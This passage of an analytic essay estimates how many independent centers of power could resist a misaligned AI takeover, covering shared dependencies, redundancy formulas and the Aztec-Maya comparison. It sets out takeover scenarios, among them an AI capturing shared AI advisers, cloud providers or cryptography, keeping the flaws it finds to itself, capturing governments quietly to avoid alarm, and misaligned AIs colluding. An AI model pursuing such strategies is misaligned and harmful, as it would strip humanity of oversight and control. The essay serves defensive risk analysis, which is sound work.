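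Medicine provides the best-known evidence. Researchers followed 19 experienced doctors whose hospitals had introduced AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. When working without the AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of examinations before it was introduced and 22.4 percent afterward. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) explains that this may not show a loss of skill, because the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection and the number of growths found per examination did not fall significantly. An earlier randomized trial had found that this kind of AI did not help doctors detect more growths, which makes it harder to believe that the 19 doctors had come to depend on it.

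Experiments outside medicine are small or artificial. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a study by Shen and Tamkin of 52 novice software engineers. Those with AI help understood the code less well and were worse at debugging, and they didn't finish much faster. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles asked for help more often when it was cheap, and those who asked did worse after the experimenters took it away. That study used a simulated assistant and covered only short-term learning, so it is weak evidence about professional skills that people build over years.

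How people use AI may matter more to their skills than how much they use it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 members of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Members whose records showed stronger signs of AI use generally improved more slowly, except for those linked to the teams for two elite programming contests. Among newer members who reached one of those contests, which does not allow AI, a larger shift toward apparent AI use was associated with better performance. These competitors may have used AI to practice harder because they knew they would have to compete without it. But the contests also select for people who have kept their skills, so the pattern does not show that banning AI would make everyone else learn.

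This evidence makes fading skill a plausible risk but does not show how large or fast it would be. People who learned to program before AI could do it for them will still be working in the 2040s, so a sudden collapse in ability seems unlikely. Rebuilding would suffer most if companies stopped hiring and training beginners, because the gap would become obvious only when the older experts retired. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest asking whether people could reverse a delegation in practice, whatever their formal right to do so. They recommend independent fallback systems, retained expertise and tested procedures for switching over. A hospital or power company could check whether it can still work without AI by regularly doing so for a day.

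### Islands as refuges

Skilled people also need somewhere to survive. The New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson have published several comparisons of island states that might survive a global catastrophe. Their 2020 paper, *The prioritization of island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics*, scored 20 island states with more than 250,000 people and no land borders on nine aspects of resilience, covering location, population, resources and society. Australia came first, followed by New Zealand and Iceland.

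Their later paper *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* combined 14 international indices into one score between 0 and 1. Australia again ranked first with 0.71, followed by New Zealand with 0.64 and Iceland with 0.58. The aim was to find places that could preserve a technological civilization as well as human lives, so the ranking comes closer to identifying centers that could rebuild than a list of remote places would. Even the best candidates had persistent weaknesses.

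Boyd and Wilson then studied catastrophes that block sunlight, such as a nuclear war, a huge volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact. They estimated whether each of 38 island nations could still feed its people after crop yields collapsed, then considered other sources of resilience. The Independent names New Zealand, Australia, Vanuatu, the Solomon Islands and Iceland as the most promising of these. New Zealand could probably feed itself, but it relies heavily on imports, particularly refined fuel, and makes too few of the essential components its machines need.

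Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands rank well mainly because they can grow enough food. Neither has much heavy industry or a large research community. People there might survive a nuclear winter better than people in Germany or Japan, but they would have far less to rebuild with.

These rankings also assume a danger that doesn't target particular countries. A virus or a volcanic cloud affects Australia less because Australia is far away. An AI could use the same rankings to single out a distant country that has engineers, mines and farms. Distance would still hinder the AI in some ways, but the scores don't measure how much.

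### The most isolated communities

Some groups already have little contact with the rest of the world. Survival International, which campaigns for Indigenous peoples' rights, counted 196 uncontacted peoples and groups in ten countries in 2025, most of them in the Amazon. "Uncontacted" means that they avoid regular dealings with outsiders, although many have met some outsiders and know there are more. They feed and house themselves without imports, so the collapse of the world economy might barely affect them. But unfamiliar diseases seriously threaten them, as do loggers and miners who enter their land.

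Antarctica has about 40 research stations that operate all year and a few dozen that open only in summer. Around 1,000 people live there in winter and about 5,000 in summer. The stations get their food and fuel from other continents, and nobody could farm the ice when the stores ran out, so they would be poor places to preserve knowledge even though their staff include scientists, doctors and mechanics.

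The COVID-19 pandemic showed how long isolation could keep out a virus. Antarctica had no reported cases until December 2020, when an outbreak reached a Chilean base. The Pacific states of Nauru and Tuvalu reported none until spring 2022. Tokelau, a New Zealand territory of three atolls with about 1,500 people, reported its first cases in December 2022, almost three years after the pandemic began. Turkmenistan has never officially reported a case, but few outside experts believe its government.

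These islands kept people out but still accepted cargo, including fuel and medicine, and the vaccines that eventually made it safer to reopen came from abroad. A global collapse would cut them off from supplies as well as from infection, so their success against COVID-19 is weak evidence of how they would manage.

### Which places could do more than survive

The three tests for a center distinguish these places more sharply than distance does. The table covers the case where the rest of the world can no longer help.

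| Type of place | Survive | Resist an AI | Rebuild industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontacted peoples | Probably, if outsiders bring no disease | No | No |
| Antarctic stations | Only until stores run out | No | No |
| Small atolls, such as Tokelau | Uncertain without imports | No | No |
| Fertile islands with little industry, such as Vanuatu | Probably | No | Not alone |
| Iceland | Probably | No | In part, with about 400,000 people |
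| Australia and New Zealand | Probably | Only weakly without allies | Probably, but slowly |

None of these places by itself passes the capability test for resisting an AI. Australia has the strongest armed forces among them, but it buys most of its imported weapons from the United States, so it is not among the ten or so independent militaries. New Zealand's forces are much smaller.

The two countries look much better as rebuilding centers. Australia has nearly 28 million people and New Zealand more than 5 million, and both have good universities, plenty of farmland and their own sources of energy. Neither makes advanced chips, so both would probably have to return to older technology for a generation or more. Older technology could still be enough to restore electricity, medicine and basic manufacturing, and people could gradually rebuild the rest from there.

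Whether Australia and New Zealand passed the autonomy test would depend on preparation. Without imported fuel, New Zealand might be unable to run the tractors and trucks its farms depend on, so it could go hungry despite having a food surplus on paper. If it came to rely on Australia for fuel and parts, the two would count as one center. Stocks of spare parts and a way to run farm machinery on local energy would help keep them separate.

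Many larger countries could also rebuild if their people and industries survived the contest. If an AI's rule ended within a few years and without mass killing, several dozen countries might be able to rebuild, from Brazil to South Korea. If most of the Northern Hemisphere were in ruins, the only ones might be Australia and New Zealand, perhaps with Iceland and a few countries in South America. After a century under an AI that let nobody practice engineering, there might be none, even if billions of people were still alive.

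## Shared dependencies that shrink the count

Most of the mergers so far have joined a center to a partner it relies on, as with Britain's missiles and the US Navy. Two centers that don't rely on each other can also fail together if both rely on some third thing. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant had more than ten backup generators in 2011, and a single tsunami knocked out nearly all of them.

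A *shared dependency* is something several centers rely on, so its failure disables them all at once. How much it shrinks the count depends on which centers rely on it, how long each could manage without it, and what an attacker would gain by controlling it, which is often worse than breaking it.

### Software

On July 19, 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Microsoft Windows computers around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) puts the number at 8.5 million, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. TechTarget reports that the outage halted airline services and disrupted healthcare organizations and government agencies, and that its effects continued into the following week.

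The failure of such a small share of machines did so much damage because they were concentrated in organizations that run critical services. These organizations have the most reason to buy strong protection, and many had bought it from CrowdStrike. Repairs were also slow, even though CrowdStrike withdrew the update in little more than an hour. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*, technicians had to apply the workaround by hand on each computer unless they could automate the job.

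The CrowdStrike outage is weak evidence about centers of power. No army collapsed, and most organizations recovered within days. The outage was also an obvious accident, and CrowdStrike helped fix it. An AI that controlled a security software supplier might prefer to leave customers' computers running and learn what was on them.

The October 2026 flaws in PHP, a free programming language behind about 70 percent of websites, came closer to a deliberate attack. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, explains that researchers had found several worrying bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 a team called Calif, with help from AI, developed working attacks based on two flaws more than a decade old. The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, then spent months getting fixes to the largest web hosts before it released them to everyone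 on October 21.

The secret mostly held. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first exploitation attempts to October 17 and says mass activity began soon after the fixes came out. But the wave of successful break-ins that Whittaker had expected did not follow, partly because of the coordination and partly because the flaws were hard to exploit. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted and reports that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their own sites.

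Most of the world's websites shared a flaw but did not fail together. A shared flaw causes a common failure only if attackers exploit it before defenders repair it. Here the defenders had a head start of several months because Calif reported the flaw, but a misaligned AI would have kept the discovery to itself. Even losing the websites would embarrass an army more than weaken it, since websites are a minor part of most centers of power.

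The repair effort depended on very few people. Whittaker cites a Reuters report in which the PHP Foundation's director described the organization as underfunded, with one full-time staff member. Many servers still lacked the fixes at the end of October.

### Cryptography

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. Armed forces need the proof as much as the secrecy, because it lets them recognize forged orders. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that intercepts and protects communications, has warned that critical infrastructure and "nearly every other facet of modern technology" depend on cryptography (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

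On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so every product that uses the affected methods has them. A customer can guard against a faulty CrowdStrike update by buying from two security companies, but that does not help with these weaknesses if both companies use the affected methods.

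The two companies have not named the methods. Tsai quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and advised people to assume that the problem covers anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main families of older public-key cryptography. The Financial Times has reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a version used in online finance. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. Otto (2026) points out in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that American officials did not say that anyone had broken current encryption.

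Nobody has shown that an AI could forge military orders today, but the announcement suggests that such discoveries are no longer rare. If two companies each found weaknesses during testing, a less scrupulous developer could probably find some too, and so could a misaligned AI with no reason to report them.

Replacing cryptography is slow. Otto reports that an executive order moved the deadline for US federal agencies from 2035 to 2030, and that Google is aiming for 2029. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Some equipment cannot support the new methods. Meanwhile, the NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted messages that they hope to read later.

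The replacement will be a shared dependency as well. Two of the main new American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on the mathematics of lattices. A few days before the joint statement, Anthropic published separate results that left it "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. It reported no practical break, and the US standards agency said it remained confident. If everyone adopts the same standards, everyone will again share any weakness in them. Security specialists therefore recommend that organizations learn to swap methods quickly, which would shorten a common failure but not prevent it.

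Centers of power that rely on messages from far away are the most vulnerable if an AI compromises communications. A British nuclear-armed submarine, which carries the prime minister's written instructions in its safe, is less exposed than an alliance whose members coordinate over encrypted links.

### Cloud services and satellites

Organizations that rent computers from the same cloud company can fail together even if they have nothing else in common. In October 2025, a fault in Amazon's Virginia data centers interrupted services as different as the messaging app Signal and the British bank Lloyds. The disruption lasted less than a day, so it doesn't show how customers would cope with a long one. An AI that captured a cloud provider could use the provider's access to customers' data and systems without interrupting their service.

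Phone networks, power grids and banks set their clocks by satellite navigation signals. The United States, Russia, China and the European Union each run a global system, and many civilian receivers have real redundancy because they can use several of them. A weapon designed around one system may not be able to switch to another.

Satellite communications are more fragmented, but a failure can still have unexpected effects. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, hackers disabled modems on a commercial satellite network that the Ukrainian military used. As a result, the German manufacturer Enercon lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines, which kept producing electricity because they could run without the link.

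### AI models

AI is the newest of these dependencies and could become the most serious, because people use it to decide what to do as well as to carry out decisions.

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modeled the general problem in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) with two firms that hire from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own human evaluator or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either evaluator. The firms choose in random order, each taking the best remaining applicant on its list. If both use the algorithm, their lists contain the same mistakes, and the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. If each uses its own evaluator, the second firm chooses from an independent ranking.

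Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that under some conditions each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, yet both would hire better people on average if both kept their evaluators. Governments choosing an AI adviser could face the same problem. It would be sensible for each to pick the best one available, but then they would all have the same one. The losses in the model come from ordinary mistakes that nobody is trying to exploit, but an AI that knew its opponents' shared mistakes could do them much more harm.

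Buying AI models from different developers helps less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time when both were wrong. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers, they would have agreed only a third of the time. Models from the same developer were more alike, but the larger and more accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even across developers and designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that mistakes became more similar as models improved.

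Some of this overlap probably comes from the questions, since one wrong answer is often more tempting than the rest and would fool people too. Multiple-choice tests are also a poor proxy for advising a government in a crisis. The 60 percent figure is still a good reason not to count two suppliers as two independent opinions, but it is not the chance that two countries' AI advisers would fail together.

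*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes experiments closer to the military case. Researchers had five language models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, play the leaders of rival nations in simulated conflicts. All five tended to escalate, although violent actions were rarer than peaceful ones. A later study of 12 newer models had similar results. If several countries each bought a different one of these models, their systems would still share a tendency to escalate.

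### Armies and their AI suppliers

Defense contractors have formed partnerships with leading AI companies, and Fujimoto and Benz expect the companies' models to become part of existing military tools. The US Defense Department is already using AI to help connect its sensors and commanders across all the services. Its plans include links to nuclear command and control, and an extended version of the program brings in allies. These links may make the forces more effective, but they make them less independent of one another. Fujimoto and Benz warn that one AI system could become a "single point of dependence" even in civilian work such as monitoring health data for outbreaks, a task they think needs a diverse set of experts.

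At least one government already treats reliance on an AI supplier as a security problem. In February 2026 the Trump administration labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, in a dispute over the company's objections to its Claude models being used for mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones. A federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to keep it from doing work the department considered necessary (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). A judge in California had found in August that the Pentagon acted illegally, under a different rule, by punishing the company for its criticism. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear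 the case.

Katsas was writing about what Anthropic might do, not about anything it had done. The ruling matters to the count because the same fear applies to every supplier that can change a model its customers rely on, and to any AI that had taken control of such a supplier. Removing one company's models doesn't remove that risk, and it may make the Pentagon more dependent on the remaining suppliers.

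MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that most kinds of warfare can only disable a country's forces, whereas a cyberattack on an AI-controlled military can also give the attacker control of them. The attacker could be a foreign enemy, someone at the company that built the system, or a leader already in power. Human soldiers offer some protection because they can desert or refuse orders. If several countries bought the same automated system, an AI that captured it might take control of all their armies at once.

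### Would the defenders have AI of their own?

Dependence on AI is also central to a public argument from July 2025 over *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which a misaligned AI gains control of the world and then kills almost everyone. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that the leading AI in the story acquires enormous powers while everyone else's abilities hardly change. He reasons that if the strongest AI could cover the fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest could fit buildings with sensors and air filters. These defenses would not have to be perfect, because a high chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already held a powerful position.

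Buterin sets three conditions for this to work, all concerning independence. Local authorities that the AI does not control must be in charge of physical security. The AI must be unable to hack everyone's defenses immediately, and it must not dominate public information so thoroughly that nobody wants to prepare. Buterin thinks the first condition could go either way, since governments might "get lazy and all depend on Palantir", the American defense software company, or might choose local and open-source technology. He says he is more optimistic about hacking than most experts, and he expects that developers with good AI will eventually find their own bugs before releasing software. To resist persuasion, he wants people to have loyal AI on their own devices.

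Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, grants that a friendly AI and a capable company could block any particular line of attack if they prepared carefully. But he expects power to be too concentrated by then. The leading AIs might have arranged a merger with their rivals or driven them out of business with better products. Defensive technology would then have to come from the same misaligned AIs, which could make a show of funding many projects while neglecting the ones that would stop them.

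He also fears that a defender six months behind would lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier and at least one of them had an aligned AI. He thinks this is unlikely because he expects aligning an AI to set a company back by more than three months.

In the discussion of Kokotajlo's post, Abram Demski doubted that even hundreds of leading companies would be enough, since they would all train their AIs with similar methods and data, and one AI's output can influence another that trains on it. The studies of correlated errors support that premise, though making the same mistakes on a test is very different from sharing a hostile goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in the same discussion, asked why nobody had built a defensive AI in advance to talk people out of delusions that AI had encouraged, if such AI can be expected to keep up.

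Tom Davidson replied to Kokotajlo that a six-month gap might be tolerable, because large-scale physical infrastructure takes years to build, and a follower could catch up during a takeover that needed it. Davidson concluded that a world where only one company had an aligned AI might still be fairly safe, and that this was a reason not to merge all the companies into a single project. His argument works best against a takeover that needs factories and robots, since an AI that relied on persuasion or captured existing software would have much less to build.

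As a check on sabotage, Davidson also suggested that a company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defenses, ask human experts for their own 50, and look for good ideas the AI had left out. Kokotajlo answered that experts could draw up a similar list of reforms for OpenAI today, and that if the company ignored the best ones, people would disagree about what that proved. Lukas Finnveden thought pressure would work if nearly everyone applied it. Kokotajlo accepted this for a company whose whole staff distrusted its AI, but he had been imagining one whose leaders trusted it.

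Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind the leading closed ones, which is between the gap Kokotajlo could accept and the one he fears. That is mildly encouraging, but the estimate covers only public models, and during very fast progress four months could mean a much bigger difference in ability than it does now. PHP2Shell provides some evidence for both sides. AI helped honest researchers find working attacks in time to warn the largest hosts, as Buterin would hope, but many servers were still unprotected after the fix was public.

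### Would misaligned AIs work together?

Bales's suggestion that people might ally with some AIs against others would fail if the AIs joined forces. Finnveden thinks that if there were no aligned superintelligence, the misaligned ones would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. GideonF, a commenter, replied that one of three such AIs might do better to side with humanity if offered 80 percent of all future resources for defeating the other two. Thane Ruthenis objected that people could neither verify nor enforce such a deal, and that any tools the AI gave them to do so would be rigged. Finnveden agreed that the AIs might not cooperate but doubted that humanity would make a credible offer of that size.

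Misaligned AIs would have to trust each other to cooperate, and nobody knows whether they could. Similar training might help, since an AI may find it easier to predict another that resembles it. The same monoculture that makes human defenders fail together could then help their opponents work together. Misaligned AIs that cooperate should count as a single opponent.

### What keeps centers independent

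The division between Chinese and Western technology may be the best existing protection against a single fault that disables systems worldwide. The BBC reported that the CrowdStrike outage largely spared China because few organizations there used the company's products. China also has its own cloud providers, navigation satellites and AI developers. The two sides did not separate their technology to resist an AI, and the separation is incomplete. Open-source software moves freely between them, both have used the same cryptographic mathematics, and their AI models are trained on much of the same text.

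Many states also rely on the same two technology systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend distributing data centers and essential parts of the chip supply across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties. This would help only if the countries could run what they hosted without the original supplier.

Some centers could stay off the network altogether. Buterin mentions the television series *Battlestar Galactica*, in which a cyberattack disables nearly every human ship but spares those without networked technology. He thinks people can do better than that. An offline system also has drawbacks, since it misses security fixes along with malicious updates and still needs spare parts and operators. Isolation makes most sense for a few functions that a center cannot do without, such as checking orders or restarting a power station.

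Manual procedures can keep a center working after its software fails, and they let people question a machine that is wrong. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when the warning system reported five American missiles. He judged the report a false alarm and did not pass it on as an attack. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the warning. Petrov was a useful check because he did not automatically trust the system. An officer who had learned to defer to it, or who had no other grounds for judgment, would have provided very little independent check.

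### Recording a dependency in the tally

Each shared dependency should have its own line in the tally, listing the centers that rely on it, what happens if it stops, what happens if an AI controls it, and any fallback the centers have tested. Two centers should count as one if the same failure would neutralize both before the AI's position was secure and neither has a working fallback.

Suppose that in the invented world of five countries, the AI still needs several months to secure its position, and the two resisting centers, Arden and Bresk, share three things.

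| Shared by Arden and Bresk | If it stops | If an AI controls or breaks it | Tested fallback | Effective count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security software | Many computers fail for a week | The AI learns both countries' plans | Repair by hand | 2 |
| Encryption method | Orders travel slowly | The AI can forge orders | Paper codes, in Arden only | 2 |
| AI adviser | Planning is slower | Both leaderships believe there is no emergency | None | 1 |

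The shared security software still leaves two centers, although both are weaker if the AI knows their plans. The shared encryption method also leaves two, because Arden has paper codes and forged orders would stop only Bresk. The shared adviser reduces the count to one, because an AI could neutralize both countries by capturing it. The entry for this world should therefore read "two, or one if the AI controls the shared adviser".

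The count should not drop by one for each shared dependency. If Arden and Bresk shared five advisers, any one of which could mislead both, they would still count as one center, though an AI would have five ways to neutralize it. Partial dependence is harder to record, but engineers have a formula for it that applies to both spare parts and states.

In the real tally, the four independent nuclear forces should stay at four for now. France and the United States use many of the same Western technology products, so a single failure could conceivably affect both, but the public record does not show whether any of those products are essential to their nuclear command systems. A careful entry would be "four, or three if one failure could disable the American and French forces together". The seven large owners of AI chips need a bigger adjustment because the six American ones probably share much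 of their software and cryptography. Their entry should be "seven, or two if the American companies fail together".

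## How redundancy raises the bar

During a blackout, a hospital with two backup generators loses power only if both fail. Engineers call this *redundancy*, and they have formulas for how much protection each spare provides. The same formulas work for centers of power if "failure" means that an AI has neutralized one. Nobody has measured an AI's chance of neutralizing a government, so every probability below is illustrative.

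### If every center is independent

Suppose an AI has the same probability, p, of neutralizing each of n centers, and the result at one center has no effect on the others. Its chance of neutralizing all of them is p^n, so it has a 50% chance of complete success when p equals 0.5^(1/n).

| Centers (n) | Chance of neutralizing all if p = 0.9 | p needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 independent nuclear forces | 66% | 0.841 |
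| 9 nuclear-armed states | 39% | 0.926 |
| 40 largest military spenders | 1.5% | 0.983 |
| 193 UN member states | About 1.5 in a billion | 0.996 |

For an even chance against nine states, the AI can fail at most about once in 14 attempts, as the last column shows. Against 193 states, it can fail at most about once in 280. But many of the 193 have small armies or none, and an AI strong enough to defeat the United States might well fail that rarely against them. A world of 193 independent states may therefore be less safe than the middle column suggests, where it looks almost perfectly safe.

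The formula also makes three assumptions that are each unlikely to be true: that one surviving center is enough to save humanity, that centers fail independently, and that p stays the same throughout the contest.

### How many survivors humanity needs

A single surviving army might not be able to reverse a takeover. If humanity needs at least k surviving centers, the AI wins whenever fewer than k are left. Engineers call this a k-out-of-n system. *Binomial Distribution And The "k-out-of-n" Case*, a short NASA guide by Adams, gives the example of a military planner who has eight helicopters and needs six for a rescue. If each helicopter works 80 percent of the time, the chance that at least six work is also about 80 percent. If the planner needed all eight, the chance would be 17 percent.

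Now suppose an AI faces nine centers with p = 0.9, and humanity needs three of them to survive. The AI succeeds if none, one or two survive. To find the chance of each result, we multiply the number of ways it can happen by the probability of each way.

| Survivors | Ways it can happen | Probability of each way | Chance of this result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9^9 = 0.387 | 38.7% |
| 1 | 9, since any center could be the survivor | 0.1 × 0.9^8 = 0.0430 | 38.7% |
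| 2 | 36, the number of possible pairs | 0.1² × 0.9^7 = 0.00478 | 17.2% |

The three results add up to about 95 percent, compared with 39 percent when one survivor was enough. In general, the AI's chance is the sum of

C(n, i) × (1 − p)^i × p^(n − i)

for every i from 0 to k − 1, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i survivors from n centers. With 40 centers, needing three survivors raises the AI's chance from 1.5 percent to 22 percent. With only four, needing two raises it from 66 percent to 95 percent.

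The right value of k depends on what the survivors can do. It might be one if the AI relies on a few large sites and a surviving nuclear force can threaten them. It would be higher if the survivors were moderately strong armies that had to find each other, agree on a plan and fight together. If all nine centers together could not dislodge the AI, then k is greater than n, and the AI's chance of success is 100 percent whatever p is.

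### One failure that takes every center

Shared dependencies, such as an AI adviser that several governments use, need another term. Let c be the probability that one shared failure neutralizes every center at once. If it doesn't happen, the AI must still neutralize the centers separately. Where one survivor would be enough, the AI's chance of success is therefore

c + (1 − c)p^n

With c = 0.3, p = 0.9 and n = 40, this comes to about 31 percent, roughly twenty times the figure for independent centers. Doubling the centers to 80 lowers it only to 30 percent, and adding more can never bring it below c. Halving c to 0.15 while keeping 40 centers lowers it to 16 percent.

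The formula also covers partial dependence. In the invented world of five countries, Arden and Bresk count as two centers, or as one if the AI controls their shared adviser. If the AI has a 30 percent chance of capturing the adviser and p is otherwise 0.9, its chance of neutralizing both countries rises from 81 percent to 87 percent. The increase is small because two centers offered little protection anyway.

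This calculation is a simplified form of the *beta-factor model*, which the nuclear engineer Karl Fleming introduced in 1975. Beta is the probability that when one component fails, a common cause has disabled the others too. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (1996) reports that engineers claimed to have some data for values between 0.07 and 0.4. The example above falls within that range, since the shared failure accounts for about a third of each center's 93 percent chance of failing. But the engineers' data came from machines, and most machines don't face an adversary searching for a weakness they share, as these centers would.

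Centers can also fail together without sharing a supplier. Littlewood describes an emergency cooling system with two similar pumps, either of which is enough on its own. If one pump fails to start, conditions are probably harsh, so the other is more likely to fail too. Suppose each pump fails 10 percent of the time. Both would fail 1 percent of the time if their failures were independent, and 10 percent if the same conditions always stopped both. The true figure should lie between these two.

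Every center faces the same AI, so a strong AI threatens all of them at once. Suppose the AI is equally likely to be a strong one, with a 0.99 chance of neutralizing any given center, or a weaker one, with a 0.81 chance. The average is still 0.9, but the chance that the AI neutralizes all 40 centers is now 33 percent, compared with 1.5 percent if the chance for each center were known to be 0.9. Almost all of that 33 percent comes from the strong AI. For 193 centers, the chance rises from 1.5 in a billion to about 7 percent. A very small estimate of the probability of takeover is therefore not credible without a good reason to rule out a strong AI.

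People who work separately can still make the same mistakes. Littlewood cites a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which several faults turned up in many of the 27 versions of one program. Governments that each wrote their own plan for resisting an AI might all overlook the same possibility.

Littlewood shows that forcing designers to use different methods could in theory make a system safer than it would be if its parts failed independently. Suppose a disempowering AI is equally likely to be good at hacking or good at persuasion. The hacking AI has a 0.9 chance of neutralizing a highly networked country, but only a 0.1 chance against a country that runs on paper and has gullible leaders. For the persuasive AI, the chances are reversed. Each country falls half the time, so if the failures were independent, both would fall 25 percent of the time. Instead, both fall only 9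 percent of the time, because one of the countries is well prepared for whichever AI appears. This advantage would disappear against an AI that was good at both hacking and persuasion.

### Capture and alarm

Zio (2025) contrasts common-cause failures with cascading failures, in which components share a load and the loss of one increases the strain on the rest, which can make them fail too. The 2003 blackout of the northeastern United States was a cascading failure. An AI could start one by turning each captured country against the next.

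Suppose an AI faces nine centers, one survivor is enough to stop it, and it has a 90 percent chance against each. Its overall chance is 39 percent. If each capture instead raises its chance against the next center by one percentage point, reaching 98 percent for the last, its overall chance is 57 percent. Captured centers may also fight for the AI, so that humanity needs two survivors. If the AI's chance against each center stayed at 90 percent, that change would raise its overall chance from 39 percent to 77 percent.

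A visible attack could instead unite the remaining centers. If each success lowers the AI's next chance by one percentage point, from 0.90 down to 0.82, it neutralizes all nine only 26 percent of the time. If the AI quietly takes three centers before the other six discover it, and its chance against each of those six drops to 0.7, it succeeds only about 9 percent of the time.

An AI could avoid the alarm by attacking every center at once, but it would then gain nothing from early captures. By these numbers, it would do best to take centers one at a time if it could stay hidden, and to attack them all together if it expected to be caught. The alarm therefore helps humanity only if people can detect a quiet capture, which is harder when they get much of their information from AI.

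Centers also differ in strength, and one strong center can matter more than dozens of weak ones. Adding 30 centers with p = 0.999 to the original nine would lower the AI's chance only from 39 percent to 38 percent, while adding one center with p = 0.5 instead would lower it to 19 percent.

Having more defenders can make each one weaker. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards to American nuclear sites after the September 11 attacks could increase the risk of theft or sabotage. His reasons included errors that affect every guard, guards who shirk because they expect others to act, and people who take more risks because they feel protected. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses.

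Governments might shirk in the same way, each assuming that the United States or China would deal with a dangerous AI. If the number of centers doubled from nine to 18 but relying on each other raised p from 0.90 to 0.95, the AI's chance of neutralizing them all would be about 40 percent, roughly the same as with nine.

### The Aztecs and the Maya

The Spanish conquests provide a rough historical test, because the centralized Aztec empire fell much sooner than the divided Maya. The Spanish took Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, in 1521, two years after landing in Mexico. *The Conquest of the Last Maya Kingdom* (Jones, 1998) dates the fall of the last independent Maya kingdom to March 13, 1697, when Spanish troops captured Nojpeten, the island capital of the Itza.

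Archaeology's *The Last Maya Kingdom* (2026) attributes the difference partly to the Maya's division into dozens of kingdoms. The historian Nancy Farriss writes that Yucatán had "no overarching imperial structure that could be toppled with one swift blow" (quoted in Indigenous Mexico's *Indigenous Yucatán*).

An empire was also more useful once the Spanish had captured it. Washington State Magazine's *Resilient Cultures* (2003) describes colonial governors replacing Aztec and Inca rulers while local elites went on collecting tribute and organizing labor. Where tribes governed themselves by consensus, European colonists pressed them to appoint leaders who could sign binding agreements. The colonists apparently found a center of power easier to deal with, even if they had to help create one. An AI might similarly favor proposals to put many armies under one command.

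Several other explanations compete with political division:

- **Wealth.** The Maya region had little gold or silver, and EBSCO, a publisher of reference articles, describes Spanish adventurers leaving Yucatán for Peru in the early 1530s. Macmillan adds that the Spanish were generally most interested in dense cities that already paid tribute. The Maya may have lasted longer partly because Spain made fewer serious attempts to conquer them.
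- **Terrain.** Yucatán was a difficult place for Spanish troops to maneuver. *Conquests*, a chapter on the invasions of the Maya states, explains that the Maya had long escaped trouble by moving into the rainforest, and did so again.
- **Disease.** Epidemics reduced the native population of the Americas to between 5 and 10 percent of its earlier size over about 150 years. They killed the Maya as well as the Aztecs, so disease alone cannot explain why one group held out so much longer. It may still have done more immediate damage in a crowded capital, where many people fell ill at the same time.
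- **Local allies.** The Aztec empire was less unified than it looked. Macmillan's *The Fall of the Aztecs* calls it "riddled with independent enclaves" that had resisted conquest, the strongest of which, Tlaxcala, joined the Spanish. But the Maya were divided too. The Xiu of Mani sided with Spain, while their rivals, the Cocom of Sotuta, fought it.

These causes are hard to separate. The fertile land that fed large cities also produced the wealth that attracted invaders and the surplus that supported an empire, so centralized states also tended to be rich and easy to reach. Two cases are too few to show how much each factor contributed. Political division probably slowed the Spanish, because they had to conquer or persuade each kingdom separately, but the size of the effect is unknown.

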